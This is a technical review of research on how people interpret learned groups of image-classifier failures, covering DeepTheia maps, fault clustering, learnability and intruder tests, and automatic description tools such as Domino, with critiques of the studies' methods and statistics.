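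The recommended pipeline's high scores also came with many clusters. It produced 174 for the 28 combinations it covered, or about six per combination. One K-means pipeline produced only 19 clusters but covered just 17 combinations. As with single-input cells, splitting the data more finely makes purity easier to achieve. The researchers argue that the extra clusters add little work, because an engineer can watch each one as a short animation. They count this as equal to inspecting one image and estimate that it reduces inspection work by 91% compared with looking at every failure. If the engineer instead looked at five images per cluster, as the same group assumed for SAFE, the reduction would be a little over half.

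These results are weak evidence of whether people can understand learned groups in general, because the researchers chose causes that already had names. A cluster made up almost entirely of masked faces is easy to understand because masks are easy to see. The scoring also leaves out every cluster that contains no image with a planted cause. Those clusters contain the model's ordinary failures, whose causes nobody knows in advance, and testers would need the most help with them.

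### Checking ordinary failures against a simulator

For three of the models, the images came from simulators, so Attaoui and colleagues knew settings such as the gaze angle for every image. They used these settings to define likely causes of ordinary failures, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two classes. The recommended pipeline covered all of these causes, with 87% purity. This coverage figure is not comparable with the earlier ones, because here the researchers dropped the 90% requirement and counted each cluster as covering its most common cause.

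In their evaluation of SAFE, Attaoui and colleagues had already used simulator settings in another way. If the images in a cluster have something in common, at least one setting should vary less within the cluster than among all the failures:

reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster ÷ variance among all failures)

For example, if the gaze angle has a variance of 400 among all failures and 20 within a cluster, the variance reduction is 95%. The researchers called a cluster explanatory if at least one setting had a reduction above 50% and an average close to a value likely to cause errors. The median share of explanatory clusters was 86% for the gaze model, 100% for a model that detects whether a driver's eyes are open, and 90% for the head-position model.

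This is better evidence than planted causes that the clusters follow real properties of ordinary failures, but it does not show that those properties caused the failures. The risky values listed for the open-eye model include the borders between gaze directions, which have no obvious bearing on whether an eye is open. A cluster could therefore count as explanatory because all its drivers were looking the same way. The researchers acknowledge that small clusters also have an advantage, because a few neighbouring images are more likely to be alike.

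### Counting clusters as faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues count each cluster of failing images as one fault. They add the correct class and the model's wrong answer to each image's VGG-16 features, so that the clusters reflect the type of error as well as the picture. They then reduce the number of features with UMAP and cluster the images with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN. They found 187 clusters for a 12-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 177 for a second network on the same photographs.

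In one study, there were too many images to inspect the clusters by eye, so the researchers drew a chart for each cluster, with one row per image, one column per feature and colours for the values, and looked for shared patterns. This checks whether the feature values in a cluster are similar, which the clustering algorithm was already designed to produce, but not whether the images share anything a person could see.

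Their second, more demanding check involves retraining the network. If one fault causes all the failures in a cluster, retraining on some of its images should fix the rest. The researchers added 85% of a cluster to the original training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15%. They also tested it on the other clusters, where the improvement should be smaller if the faults are distinct. They did this for the ten largest clusters of each network, repeating the random split five times. The original networks had misclassified all these images, so accuracy started at 0%.

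The 12-layer network reached 66.64% on held-out images from the same cluster and 27.74% on other clusters. (The ten results listed for the same cluster actually average 64.64%.) The second network reached 69% and 29.80%. So the images in a cluster share something that retraining can use, and other clusters share less of it.

But the images in a cluster need not share a fault. The clustering uses the correct class and the wrong answer, so a cluster may consist largely of, say, cats that the network called dogs. Retraining on most of them could make the network more likely to answer "cat" for similar pictures, which would fix many of the held-out images even if they had originally failed for several reasons. A useful control would be to retrain on randomly chosen cats that the network called dogs, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

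Retraining the 12-layer network on failures from one cluster also improved its results on the other clusters, always by between 27% and 29%, whichever cluster was used. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones, but in that case some clusters should help the others much more than the rest do. The similar figures look more like a general effect of retraining, which can change the answer on many borderline images. Retraining without adding any failures would show how large that effect is.

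In 2026, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues still use such clusters as the reference for faults, counting 319 on CIFAR-10, 690 on CIFAR-100 and 5,801 on ImageNet. They use these counts to evaluate CAFD, their tool for choosing which test images to label. It chooses them partly by the named concepts in each image. When CAFD chose 100 CIFAR-10 images, the images fell into 75 different clusters, compared with 68 for the next best method. CAFD's choices are therefore more varied as measured with VGG-16. Whether they expose more faults depends on whether different clusters represent different faults, an assumption that the original retraining check tested on 20 large clusters.

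### Repair without reading

If retraining on a group of images fixes the model, it may not matter whether people can tell what the images have in common. People might miss the shared feature or misname it, whereas a repair can be tested on new images. Using only groups that people can understand could also mean ignoring weaknesses that a developer could fix but that depend on patterns people cannot see.

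The user gives SAFE a pool of new, unlabeled images, and SAFE selects those closest to the existing clusters of failures. In the head-position example, it selected 154 images from a pool of 4,103. Someone then has to label the selected images before the model is retrained on them. Attaoui and colleagues report that this retraining improved accuracy by up to 35% over the original models.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also tested whether DeepTheia's failures are useful for repairing the model. They split the failures from each run in half, fine-tuned the model on one half, and tested it on the other. For digits, the fine-tuning data also included the full original training set. Accuracy on the held-out failures rose from 0% to 99.59% when the map used the strong classifier's features, and to 99.96% when it used VGG-16's. Accuracy on the original test set stayed at about 99.3%.

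The results for pizza photographs were much less consistent:

| Features used for the map | Held-out failures, after fine-tuning | Original test set, before | Original test set, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model's activations | 51.16% ± 16.80 | 79.17% | 76.73% ± 0.03 |
| VGG-16's activations | 63.33% ± 28.18 | 79.22% | 76.58% ± 0.02 |

The wide spread suggests that some runs fixed nearly all the held-out failures and others only a minority. Accuracy on the original test set fell by about 2.5 percentage points, or about 25 extra errors per 1,000 ordinary photographs. The researchers say this drop was not significant, but it is many times the variation between runs.

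DeepTheia's images probably did not cause this fall, because accuracy also fell, to 76.68%, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ten pizza pictures from an ordinary image generator. ImageNet's full training set was too large to use, so in both cases they replaced it with a small set of photographs from other classes. The model may therefore have lost some of what it had learned.

The experiment gives only limited evidence that grouping helps. The map helps DeepTheia search for varied failures, but the fine-tuning pools them all and ignores which cell each one came from. To show that the map makes fine-tuning more effective, the researchers would need to compare it with fine-tuning on failures found without a map. Fine-tuning on ordinary pizza pictures does not provide that comparison, because they tested the resulting model on other ordinary generated pictures rather than on DeepTheia's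 failures. The held-out half may also contain close variants of the images used for fine-tuning, since DeepTheia creates images by repeatedly altering earlier ones.

A group can lead to a successful repair and still be unreadable to people. Suppose an image classifier fails on photographs with a faint texture that people cannot see. A cell containing only these failures would have an impurity of 0, and fine-tuning on half of them might fix the rest, but a person looking at the cell would see unrelated photographs. Conversely, a group of thin 5s is readable even if the classifier misclassifies exactly half of them, which would give the group the worst possible impurity.

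### Generated failures that are not errors

All these scores assume that a failure is the model's mistake, which may not be true for generated images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one that a person can confidently assign to one of the model's classes. A digit that has turned into a scribble is invalid. A 5 that has been altered to look like a 6 can be valid but have the wrong label.

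Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators and had 220 crowdworkers classify the resulting images, with two people judging each one. They left out images on which the two disagreed about validity. One generator, DeepJanus, alters digits by moving points on their outlines, as DeepTheia does. All its handwritten digits were valid, and people still read 93% of them as a 5, the original label.

If DeepTheia's digits are similar, its repair results have a different meaning. A classifier that scores 99.96% on the held-out failures labels almost all of them "5". If people would read 7% of those images as some other digit, fine-tuning has taught the classifier to mislabel them, and these errors count as improvements in the experiment. The same images could fill a cell with apparent failures and give it an impurity of 0.

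Other generators and datasets had much worse problems. Sinvad, which uses a generative network, produced valid images of house numbers 90% of the time, but only 9% of those kept their original label. DeepJanus also scored only 9% on house numbers, so altering outlines is not safe for every kind of image. The study did not include a diffusion model like the one DeepTheia uses for photographs. Zohdinasab and colleagues say that naming the object in the text prompt guarantees a correct label, but they report no human check of this.

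Automatic checks can replace people only in part. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that learn to reconstruct a model's training images and reject any new image that they reconstruct badly. The programs agreed with people about validity 78% of the time, but they don't check whether the label is still correct. They also tend to reject images that are readable but look unlike the training data. People found 61% of DeepJanus's house numbers valid, while one program accepted 1% and the other none. By contrast, both programs accepted all 20 images that Sinvad generated for ImageNet, but the two human judges agreed with each other on only ten, and they rejected four of those as not showing any real object.

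## Testing whether people see that a group belongs together

Finding out whether the members of a group look alike to people requires asking people. Zohdinasab and colleagues asked crowdworkers, who usually found images from one DeepTheia cell more alike than images from scattered cells. Other researchers have used stricter tests on other kinds of learned groups, and their results depend heavily on what people have to distinguish the group from.

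### What DeepTheia's crowdworkers judged

The researchers ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One survey used digits and the other used ImageNet photographs. For each, they took a map made with the best-performing feature extractor, picked ten cells at random and drew four images from each cell. They showed each set of four beside another set of four, drawn from cells at least nine apart on the 25-by-25 grid. Workers chose the set they considered "more cohesive (i.e. contains more similar images)" or answered that there was no difference.

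The survey had sensible safeguards. The same-cell set appeared sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and the practice examples showed clothing, so they gave no hints about digits or photographs. An eleventh question showed the same images on both sides. The researchers kept only the workers who answered that the two sides were equal, which left 40 workers per survey.

| Images | Same cell more alike | Scattered cells more alike | No difference |
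|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 78.25% | 4.00% | 18.50% |
| ImageNet photographs | 78.25% | 8.75% | 13.00% |

The digit row adds up to 100.75%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. The number of answers is also unclear. The paper describes 40 responses per dataset, each a single three-way choice, and uses those 40 in its statistical test. But 78.25% of 40 is 31.3, which is not a whole number. It is exactly 313 out of 400, which fits 40 workers answering ten questions each. If the total is 400, the digit row's percentages add up to 403 answers, three too many. This doesn't change the main result, because the same-cell set would still be far ahead if three answers were removed from any column.

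The small number of cells matters more, because all 400 answers about digits concern the same ten cells, on a map that typically has hundreds. An average of 78.25% could mean that about 78% of workers recognised each cell as the more similar set, or that 95% did so for eight of the cells and only 11% for the other two. In the second case, a tester should expect about one cell in five to look like a jumble. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases, and asking more workers about the same ten cells would not make the estimate for the whole map much more reliable.

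The sample also leaves out part of the map, because each question required a cell with at least four images and the researchers counted only one image in about 40% of cells. DeepTheia creates images by altering earlier ones, so some sets of four may include variants of the same original, which would look alike regardless of what the features measured.

### What the result supports

The study does show that position on the map is related to how similar the images look to people. If DeepTheia had placed the images at random, neither set would have looked more alike than the other.

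However, a fairly poor map could pass the same test. Suppose the horizontal axis follows stroke thickness and the vertical axis follows a feature people cannot see. Four 5s from one cell would all have similar strokes, while four from distant cells would usually range from thin to thick. Most workers would choose the same-cell set, even though they could not interpret the vertical axis. The survey never varied one axis while holding the other fixed, so its results cannot show whether workers understood either axis alone.

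The task was also easier because the scattered cells were far apart. The researchers set the minimum distance between them to nine, the largest value that still allowed ten different scattered sets. A tester reading a map has a harder task. If cell (9, 4) is full of failures and cell (10, 4) is not, the tester needs to know what changes between them, and the survey includes no comparisons between neighboring cells.

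Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that misclassified images in the same cell form a cohesive group, which may point to an understandable reason for the failures. But they picked the cells at random rather than by failure rate, so the sample may include many cells that the classifier handles well. If those cells look just as cohesive as the failing ones, cohesion cannot explain why the classifier fails in some cells and not in others. Workers also never had to name what the images shared.

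The paper's conclusion makes the stronger claim that DeepTheia preserves the cohesiveness and understandability of maps made with expert-defined features. The survey included no such maps, so we don't know whether workers would have found cells defined by slant and boldness more or less cohesive than DeepTheia's.

### Picking out a new member

A person can call a group cohesive without being wrong, because the question asks for an impression. The learnability test of Laina and colleagues, in which people pick out a group's new member, has a correct answer. The researchers call the resulting score coherence:

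coherence = P(h(R, a, b) = z)

Here R is the set of ten reference images that the person studies first, and a and b are the two new images in the order shown. That order is random, and z is 0 if the group's member comes first and 1 if it comes second. The person's answer is h, so P is the probability that h is correct. Each group had 20 tests and three people answered each test, so a group with 54 correct answers out of 60 would score 90%.

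The groups came from two methods that train networks on unlabelled photographs. SeLa learns features and sorts the photographs into clusters at the same time. MoCo only learns features, so the researchers clustered its features with K-means. Each method produced 3,000 clusters of ImageNet photographs.

To see whether people did better on clusters that match familiar categories, the researchers computed each cluster's purity from ImageNet's 1,000 labels:

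purity = 1 − H ÷ log 1000

H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, which grows as the images spread over more labels. A cluster with a single label has a purity of 1, one divided equally between two labels has a purity of 0.90, and one spread evenly over about 90 labels has a purity of 0.35. The experiments with planted causes of failure measured purity differently.

The researchers tested ten clusters in each purity band, with two kinds of wrong option. One was a random image from outside the cluster. The other, called a hard negative, came from the cluster whose average features were closest. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct choices:

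| Purity | SeLa, random image | SeLa, most similar cluster | MoCo, random image | MoCo, most similar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 98.8 | 64.7 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

When the wrong option was random, people almost always answered correctly for all but the least pure clusters. Their accuracy was close to the 99.0% they scored on 20 of ImageNet's own categories. So a group does not have to match an existing label to be recognisable. For example, one SeLa cluster of middling purity consisted of babies. ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most common label in the cluster was "bassinet". Many of the least pure clusters, by contrast, contained blurry or grainy photographs.

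Performance fell sharply when the wrong option came from the most similar cluster. If people either know the answer or guess between the two options, and they know it in a share k of the tests, they will be right in k + (1 − k)/2 of them, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this estimate, people knew the answer for SeLa's purest clusters in about 98% of tests when the wrong option was made up of random images, but in only 44% when it came from the most similar cluster. For the least pure band of clusters, the shares were 44% and 11%.

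People scored almost the same when telling the least pure clusters from random images (71.8%) as when telling the purest clusters from similar ones (72.2%). The least pure clusters were hard to make sense of, while the purest were easy to recognise but hard to tell from their neighbours. A learnability score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the wrong option.

A low score against the most similar cluster also doesn't necessarily mean that a group is unreadable. With 3,000 clusters for 1,000 labels, both methods probably split many categories. Laina and colleagues found that the supposedly wrong image often showed a very similar concept or the same one, so some easily recognised clusters scored badly. They warn against judging coherence from hard negatives alone. Some splits were visible, though. For example, SeLa separated close portraits of snow leopards from full-body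 views, and beach volleyball from indoor volleyball.

A feature map makes this problem more likely, because its grid divides each feature's range without regard to visible differences. Two neighbouring cells may both contain ordinary thin 5s. People would then do little better than chance at telling the cells apart, even if they could easily recognise thin 5s.

### Finding the intruder

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues had already used this kind of test on text in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They studied topic models, which find sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Users of these models commonly treated the sets as meaningful themes, but nobody had measured whether people agreed that they were.

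In the word intrusion test, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in a topic, and the sixth is an intruder. In a list such as dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people spot "apple" immediately. The researchers chose intruders that were improbable in the topic being tested but probable in another one, so that people couldn't reject a word simply for being rare. The score is the share of people who find the intruder:

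model precision = number of people who pick the true intruder ÷ number of people

Guessing would give a score of one in six, or about 17%. A score well below that is also informative. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic, because it did not fit the clear political theme they saw. Similarly, if most people in an intruder test on a map cell reject the same genuine member, the cell probably has a recognisable core and one stray image, whereas if their choices scatter, they may see no pattern.

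*Reading Tea Leaves* also compared three topic models on newspaper and encyclopedia articles, and the results give a reason not to infer readability from a good automatic score. The correlated topic model was usually the best at predicting the words in unseen documents, but people found its topics the hardest to interpret. Models that predicted better tended to have lower precision, and the researchers suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained.

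They also suggest that the correlated topic model may have done poorly because the intruder came from a closely related topic. People could then have understood the topic and still missed the intruder, just as they can recognise a cluster of photographs but fail to tell it apart from the nearest cluster.

### Predicting what activates a unit

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) classifies the intrusion test as a form of prediction, because people show they understand a model by telling its real output from a corrupted one. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied the prediction idea to units inside an image classifier in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs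 would activate it strongly.

People were right 92% of the time when the example pictures were real photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images that the researchers generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without any examples, people did little better than chance. Accuracy fell to 73% when people saw a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others, so crowdworkers may be suitable testers for this kind of task.

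The researchers deliberately made the task easy by taking the new photographs from those that activated the unit most and least. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easy test on 767 units from nine networks. When the examples were real photographs, accuracy was around 80% for every network.

They then made the test harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Even with this small change, accuracy dropped steeply when the examples were real photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the best understood in the harder tests.

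This is a better guide to feature maps than the 92% figure because a map covers the whole range of each feature. Most of its cells lie between the ends of that range, where people would find the feature hardest to judge. Someone who can tell the far left of a DeepTheia map from the far right may still not see what changes between columns 9 and 10.

### Answers by elimination

Another weakness of choosing between two options is that people can score above chance even when the examples reveal little or nothing about what the unit detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test as a control, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units from one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% on units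 from another, ViT-B/32.

People could still choose the right photograph by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating examples all show corn, and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the other must be the answer.

This affects comparisons between models as well as individual scores. In the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which suggested that ResNet-50 was slightly easier to understand. The order reverses if the control experiment's scores are used as baselines, because people scored 23 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above the baseline for ViT-B/32.

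Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. Participants studied examples of a feature, then either clicked where they thought it appeared in a new photograph or described it in a short sentence. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's activations using only a few of many available features. On the clicking task, a score of 50 corresponds to the average activation in the photograph. Features from a network trained on labelled photographs scored 86, while those from four general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80.

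Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks, yet these features had the lowest score on the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of them agreed least. This is one reason to be wary of a survey like DeepTheia's, which records only whether a group seems alike. Feeling confident in a description is different from judging that a group seems alike, but both rest on an impression with no right answer to check it against.

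The comparison between networks may also matter for DeepTheia, because Zohdinasab and colleagues plan to try newer feature extractors, including vision transformers, the type of network that Colin and colleagues tested. Among the six networks in that test, those that performed better on visual tasks did not tend to have more readable features. Six networks are too few to establish a general rule, and DeepTheia combines activations with PCA instead of a sparse autoencoder. Still, its developers would need to test with people whether a new extractor's cells are readable, and could not assume that a more capable network makes them more readable.

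Clicking would not work for every map cell, because some properties, such as the slant of a whole digit, have no particular location in the image the way a detached top bar on a 5 does. For a map defined by such properties, choosing between images is still the more practical test, as long as researchers also measure how often people succeed without useful examples.

### Small differences in the same feature

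Researchers have recently revived the intruder test to assess features in language models. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used sets of five short passages. Four activated a feature, and the fifth, the intruder, did not. The researchers took the test themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Their success rate was 78% when the four activating passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

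A variation of their test comes closest to the problem of neighbouring cells. All five passages activated the same feature, but one activated it at a different strength. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, took this test instead of people. When the two strengths were close, it usually did little better than guessing. Its best result was 51%, with four passages from the strongest tenth and an intruder from the weakest. With four weak passages and one strong one, it scored about 13%, which is worse than chance.

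The features may therefore carry some information about degree, but the model detected it only when the differences were large, and only in one direction. A test of map cells should also check both directions, using examples from cell A with an outsider from cell B and then the reverse, because people might recognise unusually thin strokes as a group but see nothing distinctive about the ordinary 5s next to them.

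People can sometimes choose correctly even when the wrong option is similar to the right one. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators used only a written description of a feature to decide which of two similar passages activated it. With the best descriptions, they were right in an average of 43.67 out of 50 cases.

### Reading the axes

None of these group tests would show what the axes of a DeepTheia map mean. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked at whether PCA can recover properties that are known in advance. They built artificial filters that differ in the spacing, angle, and light-dark order of the stripes they respond to. They then applied PCA to the filters' outputs and generated images to show what changed along each axis.

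PCA recovered the spacing and the light-dark order but not the angle. A related method, independent component analysis, recovered all three. The researchers suggest that PCA may have missed the angle because its axes must be perpendicular. The late layers that DeepTheia uses respond to far more complicated patterns than stripes, so DeepTheia's two axes may well be harder to interpret.

The researchers interpreted the images themselves, and they acknowledge that this risks confirmation bias, because people more readily notice changes they expect. A tester who suspects that thin strokes cause failures may see strokes getting thinner along an axis that mostly reflects something else. The forced-choice test used for network units could reduce this problem. People would see images from both ends of an axis, then decide which of two new images lies further along it. The two new images should have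 the same position on the other axis, and some pairs should be close together on the axis being tested.

### A test for neighbouring cells

Laina and colleagues' design is the best starting point for testing a map's cells, because people only have to recognise new members and don't have to describe anything. The main change would be to choose the wrong option by its distance on the map.

For example, a participant might study ten 5s from cell (9, 4), then choose between a new 5 from that cell and one from the cell next to it. In other trials, the outsider would come from three cells away, or nine. Suppose three maps gave the following results, which are invented for illustration:

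| Distance of the outsider | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 76% | 52% | 50% |
| 3 cells | 91% | 82% | 51% |
| 9 cells | 98% | 97% | 54% |

On map A, people can often recognise individual cells. On map B, they can't tell a cell from its immediate neighbour, but they can recognise the region around it. B's grid is probably too fine, so a tester should read several adjacent cells together. On map C, people can't tell even distant cells apart, so a cell's position on the map means little to them. Testing only neighbouring cells would make B and C look almost equally bad, and testing only distant cells would hide the difference between A and B.

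The outsider should sometimes differ from the group only in its column and sometimes only in its row. If people can spot it when the column differs but not when the row does, only the horizontal axis follows something they can see. Researchers should also keep altered versions of the same original image out of the test, because people could match those without noticing anything about the group.

Some trials should use reference images from unrelated parts of the map. If people still choose correctly in 58% of those trials, the baseline for the other trials is 58%, not 50%. This could happen if, for instance, one image looks more typical of a 5 and people tend to choose it whatever examples they have seen.

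About 400 answers at each distance would give a margin of error of about five percentage points if the answers were independent. Each DeepTheia survey apparently collected about that many. It would be better to spread the answers over many cells than to ask everyone about the same ten. In a pilot study on network units, Colin and colleagues found that testing more units stabilized the average more than repeating tests on a few.

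The sample should include enough cells with high failure rates to report their results separately, since those are the cells a tester will try to interpret. It should also include cells from a map based on slant and boldness, using the same images and distances. People may struggle to separate neighbouring cells there too, because a small change in slant can be hard to see even when they know what the axis measures.

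## Putting a learned group into words

A group can score well on learnability and badly on describability. For example, a tester may recognise a cell of misread 5s but be unable to describe it well enough for someone else to recognise it. This matters when someone else has to collect more of them and may have only the tester's description to work from.

### Replacing the examples with a description

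Laina and colleagues tested describability with the same pairs of images as learnability, but replaced the ten reference images with a short description, D:

describability = P(h(D, a, b) = z)

This is the coherence formula with D in place of R, so it again gives the probability of a correct choice. Each person could answer only one question per group per day, so that the pairs themselves would not teach them the group. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct choices:

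| Groups | Ten examples | Description by a person | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, purity 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| SeLa, purity 0.6 to 0.7 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| SeLa, purity 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| MoCo, purity 0.3 to 0.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo, purity 0.6 to 0.7 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| MoCo, purity 0.9 to 1.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet categories | 99.0 | 95.6 (category name) | not tested |

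For most clusters, a few words worked nearly as well as ten pictures. The exceptions were the least pure clusters. For MoCo's least pure clusters, people did much worse with a person's description than with examples. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 80% of the tests with examples but only 57% with the description. So the pictures within these clusters had something in common that people could see but the describer failed to put into words.

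For SeLa's least pure clusters, the description worked better than the example images. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase such as "low quality photo" can be clearer than the photos themselves. Someone shown ten grainy photos of unrelated things may search for a shared subject and overlook the graininess.

Even ImageNet's own category names did slightly worse than pictures. The names included "admiral" and "monarch", which refer to butterflies in ImageNet, so some readers may have looked for a person.

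The high describability scores may overstate how well the descriptions identify a cluster, because the wrong option was apparently a random image. The published results include no describability scores for the harder comparison with the most similar cluster, where learnability fell sharply. The automatic descriptions would probably have done badly there, because the 3,000 SeLa clusters had only 2,136 different captions, and 27 clusters shared the caption "biological species perched on a branch". A person could use that caption to rule out a photograph of a teapot, but not to tell the 27 clusters apart. Describing one map cell as "a thin 5" would have the same weakness.

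### Choosing one caption for many images

Laina and colleagues produced the automatic descriptions by running an ordinary captioning program on each image and then choosing one caption to stand for the whole cluster. They score each candidate caption s:

score = average distance from s to the cluster's other captions − average distance from s to other clusters' captions

The lowest score wins. To compute distances, a language network turns each caption into a list of numbers, and captions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose a cluster contains close portraits of snow leopards and has these candidates, with invented distances:

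| Caption | Distance to own captions | Distance to others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| The face of a snow leopard | 0.35 | 0.85 | −0.50 |
| A snow leopard yawning beside a keeper | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |

"An animal" is closest to the cluster's own captions, but it is also fairly close to captions outside the cluster. The caption about the keeper is distinctive but fits few of the portraits. The rule selects a caption that is more distinctive than "An animal" and fits more of the portraits than the one about the keeper.

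The second term made less difference than this example suggests. As an automatic check, the researchers searched the web for each caption, retrieved ten images, and recorded which of the 3,000 clusters the network assigned them to. The network assigned 7.88% of the images to the right cluster, compared with 7.64% when the rule ignored other clusters' captions. On the clusters used in the human tests, the figure was 12.57% for automatic captions and 18.35% for people's descriptions. People's descriptions were therefore noticeably more specific, although the two-way choice had shown little difference.

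The rule also cannot produce a description that no image received. It selected "tennis ball" for a cluster of things made of felt and "cup of coffee" for a cluster of black circles. Captioning programs learn mostly from descriptions of objects, so they rarely mention a material or a shape. If such a program captioned every image in a DeepTheia cell "the number five", no selection rule could recover "thin strokes" from the captions.

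### Looking up the nearest phrase

Domino, the slice-finding tool, chooses from phrases prepared in advance. For ImageNet photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made 10,000 candidates by putting each of the most frequent words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For portraits of celebrities, they had a language model fill the blanks in thirty templates. For X-rays, they used text from physicians' reports.

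CLIP embeds images and phrases in the same space, so Domino can compare them directly. Domino averages the embeddings of the images in a slice, giving more weight to images that fit the slice better, and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then takes the dot product of the result with each phrase's embedding and uses the highest-scoring phrase as the description.

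The subtraction stops Domino from just naming the object. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for stop signs and one for snow. A slice of missed stop signs averages (0.9, 0.6), while all stop signs average (0.9, 0.1). "A photo of a stop sign" has the embedding (1, 0) and "a photo of snow" has (0, 1). Without the subtraction, the stop-sign phrase scores 0.9 and the snow phrase 0.6, so Domino picks the stop-sign phrase, but the tester already knows the slice contains stop signs. Subtracting the average for all stop signs changes the slice to (0, 0.5), so the snow phrase scores higher, at 0.5 to 0.

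Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on planted slices of natural images, where they knew the right name:

| Why the model did badly on the slice | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Reliance on something that accompanied the class | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels in training | 39.0% | 48.7% |

This is impressive given the thousands of phrases to choose from, but in more than 40% of cases the top ten did not include the right name. Some of these errors may come from the grouping, since Domino cannot name a slice it failed to find. However, the test may be easier than real use, because every planted slice already had a name and real failures may not have one.

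The scoring accepted only the exact name or a listed synonym, so it may have rejected some useful phrases. *GH-ESD* (2025) scores more loosely, by having a language model judge whether a description means the same as a known error pattern. In its prompt, "non-upright face" counts as similar to a face with extreme head tilt, but not to a bicycle lying on the ground. Both methods require knowing the right answer in advance.

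Domino's descriptions can be strange when researchers did not plant the groups in the data. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) ran Domino on photographs of animals. Its descriptions of fox groups included "a photo of the arctic", which is plausible, but also "a photo of oil shale" and "a photo of the titanic sinking". They were promoting a rival tool that starts from named concepts, and they adjusted Domino's settings to return about as many groups as their own tool, so these examples may not show Domino at its best. Still, Domino always returns the highest-scoring phrase, even if no candidate phrase fits the group.

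Rezaei and colleagues also investigated the cause by measuring distances in CLIP's space between celebrity portraits labelled with properties such as hair colour. Two portraits that shared at least five labelled properties were farther apart than two random portraits 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if sharing properties made no difference. A cluster of nearby images will therefore tend to include some that lack the property a person would use to describe the cluster, and leave out others that have that property.

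Newer tools can write a description instead of looking one up. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) put ten images from each cluster into a collage and asked GPT-5 mini for five words describing what they had in common, most important first. On photographs of dogs, the method identified disturbances that the researchers had added to simulate difficult conditions. On military vehicles, it described the surroundings, but the descriptions of different clusters overlapped. One reason may be that the vehicle images had less varied surroundings. Another may be that GPT-5 mini was given only one cluster at a time, so it could describe what the images shared but not what set them apart from other clusters. The researchers conclude that the method does not yet justify fully automatic testing.

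### Comparing the words in medical reports

Hospital X-rays come with text that somebody has already written. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, use this text to describe the failures of chest X-ray classifiers. They first find a slice with many errors, using Domino's clustering method on embeddings of the images, the reports, or technical data about each scan. They then compare the slice with a reference set of images from the same class that the classifier got right. For each word, they calculate:

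distinctiveness = average TF-IDF in the error slice − average TF-IDF in the reference set

A word's TF-IDF is high when it occurs often in one report but appears in few reports overall. If "tube" has an average TF-IDF of 0.12 in the error slice and 0.03 in the reference set, its distinctiveness is the difference, 0.09. If "chest" averages 0.02 in both, its distinctiveness is 0, however often it occurs. The researchers also use an image-and-text network to check whether each word matches the X-rays in the error slice better than those in the reference set.

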